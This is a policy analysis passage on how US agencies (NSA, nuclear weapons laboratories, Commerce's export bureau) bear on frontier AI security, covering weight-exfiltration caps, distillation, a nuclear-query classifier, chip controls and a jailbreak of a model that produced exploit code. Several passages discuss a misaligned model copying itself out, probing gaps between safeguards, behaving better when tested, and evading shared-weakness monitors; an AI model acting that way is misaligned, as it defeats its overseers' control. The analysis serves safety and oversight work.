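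Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic, says better security would require them to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow development (Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). A company racing its rivals will hesitate to risk that delay. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise, which the intelligence agencies can do. Anne Neuberger, the former NSA official, thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", but the agencies have no power to impose such requirements.

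### How a limit on outgoing data slows a thief

Frontier models are large, which makes them harder to steal. The weights can fill a terabyte or more, while each answer to a customer takes up very little space, so a company can cap the data that leaves its servers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that a cap might hold even if an attacker fully controlled the servers, because the cap is simple to enforce. Anthropic has adopted such limits, according to the researcher Roy Rinberg.

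If $W$ is the size of the weights and $R$ is the most data that can leave in a day, copying the model takes at least

$$T = \frac{W}{R}$$

days. For a one-terabyte model the times are roughly these:

| Limit on outgoing data | Whole model | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a 10-gigabit-per-second line | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 terabyte a day | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 1 day |
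| 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 accounts, all stealing | 20 months | 2 months |
| 1 gigabyte a month, one account | 83 years | 8 years |

The last column matters because RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs a tenth of the data or less. A copy with less precise weights may work nearly as well, and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. RAND suggests the monthly allowance for researchers who run their own code on the weights, and gives 50 as an example of how many accounts should have one.

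*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains why the differences between these rows matter. A leak that takes minutes ends before anyone can respond. One that takes days or weeks gives a security team time to find the intruder. A leak that takes years may not be worth attempting, since the model will be out of date by the time it finishes.

A cap on outgoing data cannot be lower than what customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* puts OpenAI's output at about a terabyte of text a day, so a cap on the company as a whole would delay a thief by only about a day. Compressing the text before it leaves would allow a lower cap, because ordinary text compresses much more than weights do. A thief who used the whole allowance would also crowd out paying customers, which someone would presumably notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps,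 which some considered extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would not work and would seriously hamper legitimate users.

A company can install a cap and take most measures up to level 3 without help from an intelligence agency. The threat intelligence and mock attacks that NSPM-11 offers companies become more useful above that level.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model is often weaker, but training it costs much less than developing the same skills from scratch. Caps on outgoing data hardly help, because a billion tokens of text take up about four gigabytes, less than half a percent of the size of a one-terabyte model.

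In September the government responded with an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe a gray market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that disguise where requests come from, and premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers. They advise American companies to look for accounts with abnormal use and to share what they find with one another and with cloud providers.

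One recommended defense against model copying is to subtly alter the answers that suspected copiers receive. This could harm safety work, because an outside researcher who sends a model thousands of test questions may look like a copier. If a company quietly gave the researcher worse answers, the test results would be wrong and nobody outside the company would know.

The evidence in the advisory is uneven. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes two models released later, GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). The accusation may still be right, and Anthropic made a similar one against DeepSeek and Moonshot the same month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. But anyone familiar with AI releases could have caught the agencies' error,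 and much of their evidence is presumably classified. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

### What theft protection does for safety

The safety benefit of preventing theft is clearest for misuse. A developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, monitors for abuse and suspends accounts. Someone who steals the weights can avoid the developer's monitoring and retrain the model to stop refusing. Anthropic's (2026) proposed framework for AI legislation classes the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" for this or a similar reason.

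A cap on outgoing data works no matter who does the copying. It would also slow down a model that tried to copy itself to outside computers, which is the case CNAS worries about most. A group concerned mainly with loss of control could therefore support data caps even if it had no interest in China.

The argument that security lets companies pause for testing is weaker. An American company six months ahead of its nearest rival could spend four of those months testing a dangerous model and still release it first. If a rival steals the weights in the first week, the company loses that option, so a company that expects theft has little reason to wait. But good security doesn't oblige a company to use its lead for testing. It may build the next model instead, perhaps with the president's encouragement, in which case the security has done little more than protect its lead in a race. An agreement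 in which the government helps guard a company's weights in return for a minimum testing period would address this problem directly.

Securing a model's weights also does not protect the methods used to build it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal these methods, some of which an employee could reveal in a short conversation. If rivals get the methods, the lead shrinks even if the weights stay secure.

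Tight security also hinders safety research. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, needs full access to the weights, which RAND's level 3 rules don't allow. A company could build more secure tools for its own staff, but outside researchers would probably wait longer for access or never get it.

### Secrecy and the search for adversaries

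Intelligence officers learn to protect their sources before almost anything else. If a CIA informant in a foreign service reports that the service has broken into an AI company, a quick and detailed warning to the company might expose him. The company may therefore get a warning that is late or too vague for its security team to act on. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the major state attacks they know of. That is a good reason to believe the agencies have information the companies need, but it also means outsiders cannot check how often the agencies share it.

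The agencies also tend to interpret events in terms of foreign adversaries. In the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, which Anthropic quotes in its position on open-weight models, they wrote that other powers' progress in AI was "challenging US economic competitiveness and national security advantages". The distillation advisory likewise presents the damage as a threat to American "technological leadership". Both statements are reasonable from people whose job is to watch foreign governments. The law also restricts what they may collect on Americans, for good reasons. But hardly anyone in an intelligence agency is responsible for noticing if a model at an American company starts working around its operators without foreign involvement. An analyst who did notice odd traffic leaving the company would probably suspect hackers first.

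The NSA has a deeper conflict, because the same knowledge serves both its missions. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can help the agency both fix American systems and break into foreign ones. On December 2 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, Faisal reports, and eight technology companies urged everyone to move to newer methods. It counts in the NSA's favor that it told the world to improve its encryption even though it reads other countries' encrypted messages. But it deserves less credit than it otherwise would, because the companies had made the discoveries and the NSA could not have kept them to itself.

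### The precedent of software flaws

When an agency finds a flaw that a product's maker does not know about, it can tell the maker, who can fix it for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. Officials decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules the White House published in November 2017. The agency that found the flaw sends it to a secretariat at the NSA with a recommendation. The secretariat informs the other members, which include the CIA and the FBI as well as the departments of Commerce, Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security. Any member with a stake has five working days to agree or object. If the members cannot settle a dispute, it goes to a review board under a White House official, and the losing side can appeal to more senior officials. Once a year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

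The members consider how many people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do, and whether a fix would reach users. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for spying or police work, and ask whether another method would work as well. They also consider how companies and allies would react if they learned what the government had known.

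The public record of how the NSA handles software flaws is thin. In 2015 the agency announced that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. It reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning Microsoft in early 2017, when it feared that a hacking tool built on the flaw had leaked. The tool did leak, and other hackers used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks that spring and summer. According to RAND, WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and NotPetya's estimated costs exceeded $10 billion.

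Congress later required yearly reports. In the first one made public, officials said they had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. Ten had already been through the process in an earlier year, so officials had presumably withheld them until 2023. They did not say how many flaws they were still withholding.

Agencies will face the same choice with AI models. NSA testers may find an input that switches off a model's safeguards. The developer would want to know about it, but it might also be useful against foreigners who rely on the model. It is unclear whether the 2017 rules cover such a weakness. The rules also exempt flaws that an agency receives under a confidentiality agreement. An AI company whose model finds flaws in other companies' software might share them with the NSA under such an agreement, and other agencies might never get a say in whether to disclose them.

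The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software flaws it finds or keep them secret. A safety group could ask for a version that covers AI models, preferably in statute, since a president can rewrite the current process at will. The new version would need a deadline for warning developers and a published count of the flaws the government keeps secret. The Commerce Department already has a seat in the current process and could bring in the testers at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The most sympathetic people at the NSA are probably in the AI Security Center, because they will look bad if someone steals a model. Their colleagues who spy on foreign networks lose a possible way into those networks each time the government discloses a flaw, and these colleagues usually have more influence.

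## Nuclear weapons laboratories: weapon safety engineering and the push for AI-driven science

Engineers at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories gain nothing from a flaw in an American warhead, whereas the NSA can use a software flaw to spy. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives. Sandia develops most of the other parts, including the equipment that keeps a weapon from going off by accident. Staff at all three have worked for decades on devices that must always work when the president orders it and never otherwise.

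AI developers have a similar problem. They want a model that is useful whenever its operators ask but never, for example, helps a terrorist or copies itself to an outside computer, and ordinary testing cannot prove that a model will never do something. The laboratories also no longer run their most convincing test. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosive since 1992, so their scientists certify warheads using simulations, old test data and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, as GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) explains. Few people in government have as much experience vouching for a dangerous machine they cannot fully test.

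### The accident limits

Besides safety and security, surety includes use control. This means letting authorized people fire a weapon promptly while stopping or delaying everyone else, for instance with the coded locks that RAND researchers helped bring about. The Department of Energy's current rules, *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (August 5, 2026), limit the chance that a weapon detonates before it receives the signals that enable it. That chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a plane crash.

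People who handle the weapons must also have two independent safeguards against every credible chain of events that could lead to an unintended detonation, so that one can break the chain if the other fails. The department prefers to remove hazards. Where that is impractical, engineers build in protection, preferably of a passive kind that works without anyone's attention. Procedures that workers have to follow are the last choice. The under secretary for nuclear security must personally approve any operation that lacks the second safeguard, and the contractors who run the laboratories may refuse any operation they think unsafe.

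Much depends on the word "independent". In December 1990 a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell reported to Congress in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). The panel thought that tests and analysis could give confidence that a single electrical safeguard would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. Two of them then meet the limit:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

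Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose one in every hundred accidents that defeat the first safeguard also defeats the second, perhaps because the same fire reaches both. The chance of losing both is then one in 100,000, ten times the limit. Many safeguards for AI look weak by this standard. A developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests and use a second model to monitor it, but if both were trained on much the same text, a trick that gets past one may well get past the other.

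Los Alamos and Livermore have long competed to design warheads, and the Drell panel proposed using that rivalry by having each laboratory lead the search for faults in the other's designs. Nobody on the team building a weapon could serve on its review team, and reviewers who lost an argument could appeal as far as the secretaries of defense and energy. In any dispute, those who said the weapon was safe would bear the burden of proof. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a mild version of this in 2025, when they tested each other's released models, but two commercial rivals will share less with each other than two laboratories with the same owner.

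### Three million trials

Suppose engineers wanted to prove the one-in-a-million limit by testing alone. If the true chance of failure is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. For 95 percent confidence they need

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Confirming by test that $p$ is no more than one in a million would take about three million staged accidents without a failure. Confirming the one-in-a-billion limit would take three billion weapon lifetimes without one, but the American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads.

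The Drell panel called it "physically impossible" to confirm such odds for all contingencies. The laboratories rely on physical analysis instead. Their engineers list the ways an accident could unfold, calculate the heat or shock that would reach each part, and test how the parts respond. About 3,000 trials can support a one-in-a-thousand claim for a single safeguard, but engineers then have to use physics to argue that the two safeguards fail for different reasons.

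It is hard to say what would play that part for an AI model. No accepted theory lets anyone read a model's weights and predict what it will do in a situation nobody has tried. Interpretability research might eventually provide one. For now, the nearest equivalent is probably a barrier outside the model. An engineer can check a cap on outgoing data, for example, or confirm that a computer has no network connection, without understanding the model. These barriers can contain a model, but they don't stop it from giving its users a subtly wrong answer.

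A misaligned model could also resemble an intruder more than a fire, because it might look for gaps between safeguards or behave better when it notices a test. The surety rules cover malicious people, but the department has published no odds for them. Instead, it specifies how long a weapon's controls must hold someone off, and it keeps the times secret. AI developers might do well to adopt a similar time-based standard. Nobody can honestly put the chance that a model will try to escape at one in a million, but a team acting as the model can find out roughly how long the safeguards would delay it.

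### Accidents and slow repairs

The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons that happened between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. Bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in January 1968, and both times the conventional explosives in their bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

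The Pentagon official Carl Walske wrote down the one-in-a-million and one-in-a-billion limits in March 1968, less than two months after the Greenland crash. That same year, the Air Force stopped flying bombers armed with nuclear weapons on airborne alert. No accident after the Greenland crash had spread plutonium by 1990, and no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. The Livermore physicist Ray Kidder called the record on nuclear explosions "perfect" in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*. Ending the airborne alert may have helped as much as any safety device.

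The Drell panel was less comfortable, because new three-dimensional computer calculations had shown that for some warheads an unintended detonation was more likely than experts had believed. Even the physical analysis had been wrong, after 45 years of work and hundreds of test explosions. Anyone who makes a comparable argument about an AI model should probably expect a bigger error.

Known problems also stayed in the stockpile for years. By 1973 experts had identified ways to improve safety, but the government began modifying weapons only in 1984. In early 1990 just over half the stockpile had the modern electrical safeguards. People had warned since 1974 about a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert, but Defense Secretary Dick Cheney didn't take it off alert until June 1990, after the concern became public.

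The military service that would use a weapon was usually the obstacle to making it safer. In 1983 the government chose a more accident-prone explosive for the new Trident warhead. Using the safer one would have meant about a tenth less range, seven warheads per missile instead of eight, or less explosive power. Officials thought the safety gain was slight because submarine crews handle the missiles in isolated places, and this argument had some merit. But Pentagon policy called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", and the people who set those requirements were the ones who would have to give up some performance. The Drell panel found that the service using a weapon always chaired the groups reviewing its safety, and that most members were officers and civilians who reported to that service.

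According to *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the watchdog organization Los Alamos Study Group, the government had mostly resolved the Drell panel's concerns by the mid-1990s, largely by retiring old weapons. The laboratories had known how to make safer weapons well before that. If they found a dangerous flaw in an AI model, they would again need someone else to act on it, and they have even less influence over an AI company than they had over the Navy.

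### A filter for nuclear questions

The laboratories' public work on AI safety has so far dealt with misuse. In April 2024, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the laboratories, began testing whether the company's Claude models could help someone make a nuclear weapon. A company would struggle to do this alone because the Atomic Energy Act keeps weapon-design information secret. That October, President Biden told the department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The Department of Energy describes NNSA on its *AI* page as the government's lead for testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk.

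After a year of tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about building nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. Because Anthropic would not share its users' conversations and NNSA would not share its secrets, they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of these from NNSA's examples, ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

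The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that a little over a quarter of the prompts were harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300, so perhaps 80 were harmless. By the $3/p$ rule, no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 4 percent.

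Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter, because people who want to build a bomb are rare. Suppose that 100,000 people ask about reactors or the news and ten ask how to make a weapon. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the classifier would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations and nine or ten harmful ones. Anthropic did get false alarms once it used the classifier on a share of real traffic. Events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second tool, which reads several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

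This safeguard is useful, and building it required something that only the weapons complex had. But an attacker would not phrase questions the way NNSA's examples do, and a miss rate of one in twenty is far from surety. It is also unclear how much of the joint work continued after February 27, 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A judge first blocked the order on March 26.

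Companies may need the laboratories less than this suggests. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, consulted experts for *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), who proposed avoiding the secrecy problem by studying earlier steps, such as the theft of nuclear material or a cyberattack on a nuclear site. Neither the classifier nor the published descriptions of NNSA's tests concern a model that evades its operators.

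### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, Trump gave the Energy Department a very different task: applying AI to scientific research. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he wrote that the country was in a race for dominance in AI and called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project. The energy secretary is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and robotic equipment into one platform, train scientific models on it, and build AI agents that test hypotheses. The stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026).

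The order sets strict security terms, requiring outside partners to pass vetting and follow rules on classified data and exports. The secretary's yearly report to the president covers six subjects, including the platform's capabilities, its users, research results and partnerships with companies, but not accidents or model misbehavior. A laboratory director could therefore comply fully without recording that an AI agent had done something its operators did not want.

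NNSA took up the order within a week. On December 1 it asked companies and universities what AI they could offer for classified work, and NNSA (2025) listed "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" among its purposes. It also wanted partners to develop "self-improving AI models" for physics and engineering. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes the version in the 2025 budget law as a loop in which a model helps design an experiment and the results are used to train the next model. This is milder than the runaway process that the phrase suggests and that many AI safety researchers fear, but nobody has published a rule for when people should interrupt the loop.

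Partnerships with AI companies were already under way. In August 2025 the Energy Department announced that OpenAI's models were running on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that had moved to a classified network that year. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that scientists were using the machine to study how plutonium ages, which is central to knowing whether old warheads remain reliable. The same partnership can therefore support weapon surety as well as faster research. CSIS reports that Sandia's researchers are working on AI for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control. A confident mistake there could do about as much harm as any AI mistake can.

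CSIS also points to a danger in the partnerships themselves. A foreign hacker who wants only a company's model weights might break into a network close to weapons work, and American officials might mistake the intrusion for spying on the nuclear arsenal and retaliate much harder than they would over commercial theft.

The pressure to go faster grew in 2026. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang 2026) describes steps by NNSA to design and build new weapons sooner. The Department of Energy says NNSA's budget request would support seven warhead programs at once, and officials told GAO that NNSA was busier than at any time in three decades. In July, Gil, an Energy Department under secretary, said that NNSA would combine the shared Genesis computers with its own research problems (ExchangeMonitor's *Gil* (2026)).

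### Managers, money and measures of success

The people who test AI models for nuclear danger mostly do not work for the managers who are speeding up weapons design. Wendin Smith, who ran counterterrorism and counterproliferation at NNSA, responded when Axios asked about the Claude tests. GAO describes that office as separate from Defense Programs, which maintains and modernizes the warheads. Defense Programs does, however, manage the surety engineers' work, along with the warhead schedules.

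The budget figures below come from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The last column is partly inference from orders and budget documents.

| Staff | Who manages them | AI money requested for 2027 | What their managers probably reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers of AI models for nuclear risk | Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation | Part of $52 million for nonproliferation | Sound, repeatable threat assessments |
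| Weapon surety engineers | Defense Programs, with an outside check by the Chief of Defense Nuclear Safety | No separate figure | Meeting the limits; warheads delivered on time |
| Teams using AI for weapons work | Defense Programs | $162 million | Tools in production; shorter schedules |
| Genesis Mission staff outside NNSA | The energy secretary, with White House direction | Most of $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office | Scientific results; use of the platform |

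Separate accounts give the testers some protection, since their money cannot simply be moved to a late warhead program, but they do not make the testers a priority. The request would raise NNSA's weapons budget by 35 percent and its nonproliferation budget by 1 percent, according to the Department of Energy. Members of Congress have raised concerns about proposed cuts to nonproliferation programs and staff, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* notes. AI spending on weapons would fall from $220 million in 2026 but would still be three times AI spending on nonproliferation.

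The separation is also weaker at the laboratories than in Washington. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia do both kinds of work, under the same directors and often on the same computers. Judging whether a model's answer would help a bomb-maker requires people who know how weapons work, and seven warhead programs need them too. The president's request for speed will probably influence a director who has to choose.

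Warhead surety has held up fairly well so far. During the push for AI, the department reissued its rules without changing the numerical requirements from 1968, and it kept an official outside Defense Programs in charge of overseeing safety reviews. No one has a comparable role overseeing the laboratories' AI. A group concerned about AI misuse should therefore talk to the counterterrorism office, which is already assigned to work on the problem and has some funding for it.

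A group interested in loss of control has a less obvious route through the surety order, which also covers the digital tools that staff use to design, produce and test weapons. Engineers must ensure that these tools perform as required and protect them against subversion "from internal or external sources". The order was presumably written with tampered chips and disloyal employees in mind, but its wording also seems to cover an AI model that helps certify a warhead. Surety engineers could use it to demand evidence that the model is not misleading the scientists who rely on it, and they have good professional reasons to do so. They would also need permission to publish their methods, since AI companies cannot learn from a safety argument that stays classified.

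## The Commerce Department's export-control bureau and control of computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of several hundred people in the Commerce Department, can sometimes make an AI company wait, while a safety engineer at Sandia can only warn the company about a dangerous model. BIS may be the most useful partner in the government for anyone who wants to slow AI development, or to check that another country is keeping a promise to slow it.

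The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) matters to AI safety mostly because of chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips. A few companies design them, and most of the best are made in Taiwan. Chips have to be shipped and installed, and inspectors can count them, whereas a thief can send a model abroad as a file. BIS already decides which foreign buyers may have the best chips. A new AI regulator would need an act of Congress, and probably years of work, to get comparable power.

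The main weakness of this case is that BIS controls exports, so it has no authority over a chip that an American company buys for a data center in Texas, and the leading developers are American. Chip controls can therefore slow Chinese developers much more directly than American ones. They could help verify an agreement between the two countries, but each side would also have to let the other count the chips it already had.

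### How a control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department regulate exports, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule takes effect. Congress exempted export controls from this requirement, so the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change them with immediate effect.

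The bureau keeps a control list of goods, software and technology, each with a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. A company that wants to ship a listed item to a restricted destination applies for a license, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy review the application. The bureau announces its review policy in advance. It refuses nearly all applications under a "presumption of denial", but an exporter has a real chance under "case-by-case review".

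According to the regulations on CustomsMobile, an applicant for a license to export AI chips must attach a purchase order and add up the computing power of the shipment, and BIS generally licenses only the quantity on the order. This should give the bureau a fairly good record of how much licensed computing power has gone where, which any verification scheme would need.

BIS also keeps a blacklist of particular buyers, the Entity List. An American company needs a license to sell them even many ordinary items.

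The quickest tool is an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately notifies one company that a particular export now requires a license. The requirement applies at once. In April 2025 BIS used such a letter to require Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to get a license before selling its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to score just below the limits on the control list.

### The chip performance formula

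BIS scores chips by "total processing performance", or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-add steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula has a 2 because engineers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Datasheet speeds usually count both operations already, so TPP is usually the advertised speed times the bit length.

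The control list entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) puts a data center chip in the strictest tier if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Including it keeps designers from avoiding the controls by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each fall under 4,800. A second tier covers weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

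Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

$$\text{TPP} = 989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800,$$

more than three times the limit. The H20 performs about 148 trillion on a chip of 814 square millimeters:

$$\text{TPP} = 148 \times 16 = 2{,}368, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{2{,}368}{814} \approx 2.9.$$

It escapes the second tier by 32 points on one test and by 0.3 on the other.

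The formula leaves out memory. The H20 reads its memory faster than the H100, which matters when a model is answering users because the chip has to fetch the weights repeatedly. A chip that is poor for training can therefore be quite good for running models. This is presumably why BIS resorted to a letter.

### Changes of policy in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the chip controls in October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified them by citing China's efforts to modernize its military. In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the bureau extended the controls worldwide and added the weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce this "AI Diffusion Rule", but it did not formally withdraw most of the rule until November 2026, leaving exporters unsure for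 eighteen months which parts still applied.

Policy on sales to China also changed several times. The administration reversed itself on the H20 in July 2025. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has better memory, and that the government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. On January 15, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. That TPP limit is more than four times the score at which the strictest tier begins.

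The exporter has to certify that the sales will not delay any American customer's order, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must prevent military and intelligence users from using the chips, including remotely. If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. None of the conditions requires anyone to test the resulting models for danger. But the condition on weights implies that BIS thinks it can set terms for models that foreigners train on licensed chips, and a safety group could ask it to set other terms.

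BIS also limits China's total purchases of each chip model to half the computing power that American customers have received. If Nvidia had sold 600,000 H200s in the United States, it could sell up to 300,000 to China, and every two more sales in the United States would allow one more to China. BIS's stated goal in the rule is "technological superiority," and a relative cap suits that goal better than it suits slowing either country down.

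Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million at one site or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In H100s that is

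$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 760.$$

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 with the same computing speed. At that rate, 760 chips would need about five months. A company willing to wait that long could therefore train a model of 2024 quality without crossing the threshold, and could perhaps do more by renting from several unconnected data centers.

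Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS also added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because the chips could be diverted to China. Many American-owned buyers are excluded from these requirements.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is unusual for an agency to announce this about its own rule. A group that spent a year persuading BIS staff might find that other people were making the decision.

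### Smuggling and location checks

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, but its range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. That uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to verify an agreement by counting chips, because 140,000 H100s could have trained any model of that period. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The November rule followed an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

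S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS wants Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. By July, the bureau had not blacklisted anyone since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008. At a House hearing that month, Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

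Some members of Congress want chips to report where they are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way of checking the location of controlled chips after export. In the usual proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time $t$, the chip's distance $d$ from the server satisfies

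$$d \le \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is about 300,000 kilometers per second. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away, so it cannot be in Shanghai. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up.

He could, however, try to extract the key and leave it on a cheap computer in Singapore. A chip that stops responding may be in China or merely unplugged. Even a perfect location check would not show what the chip was computing, so inspectors verifying a limit on training would also need other evidence. China may also refuse to buy such chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20 and cited American proposals for location tracking.

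### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organizations that use it to find and fix software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American and British government testers tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

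Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

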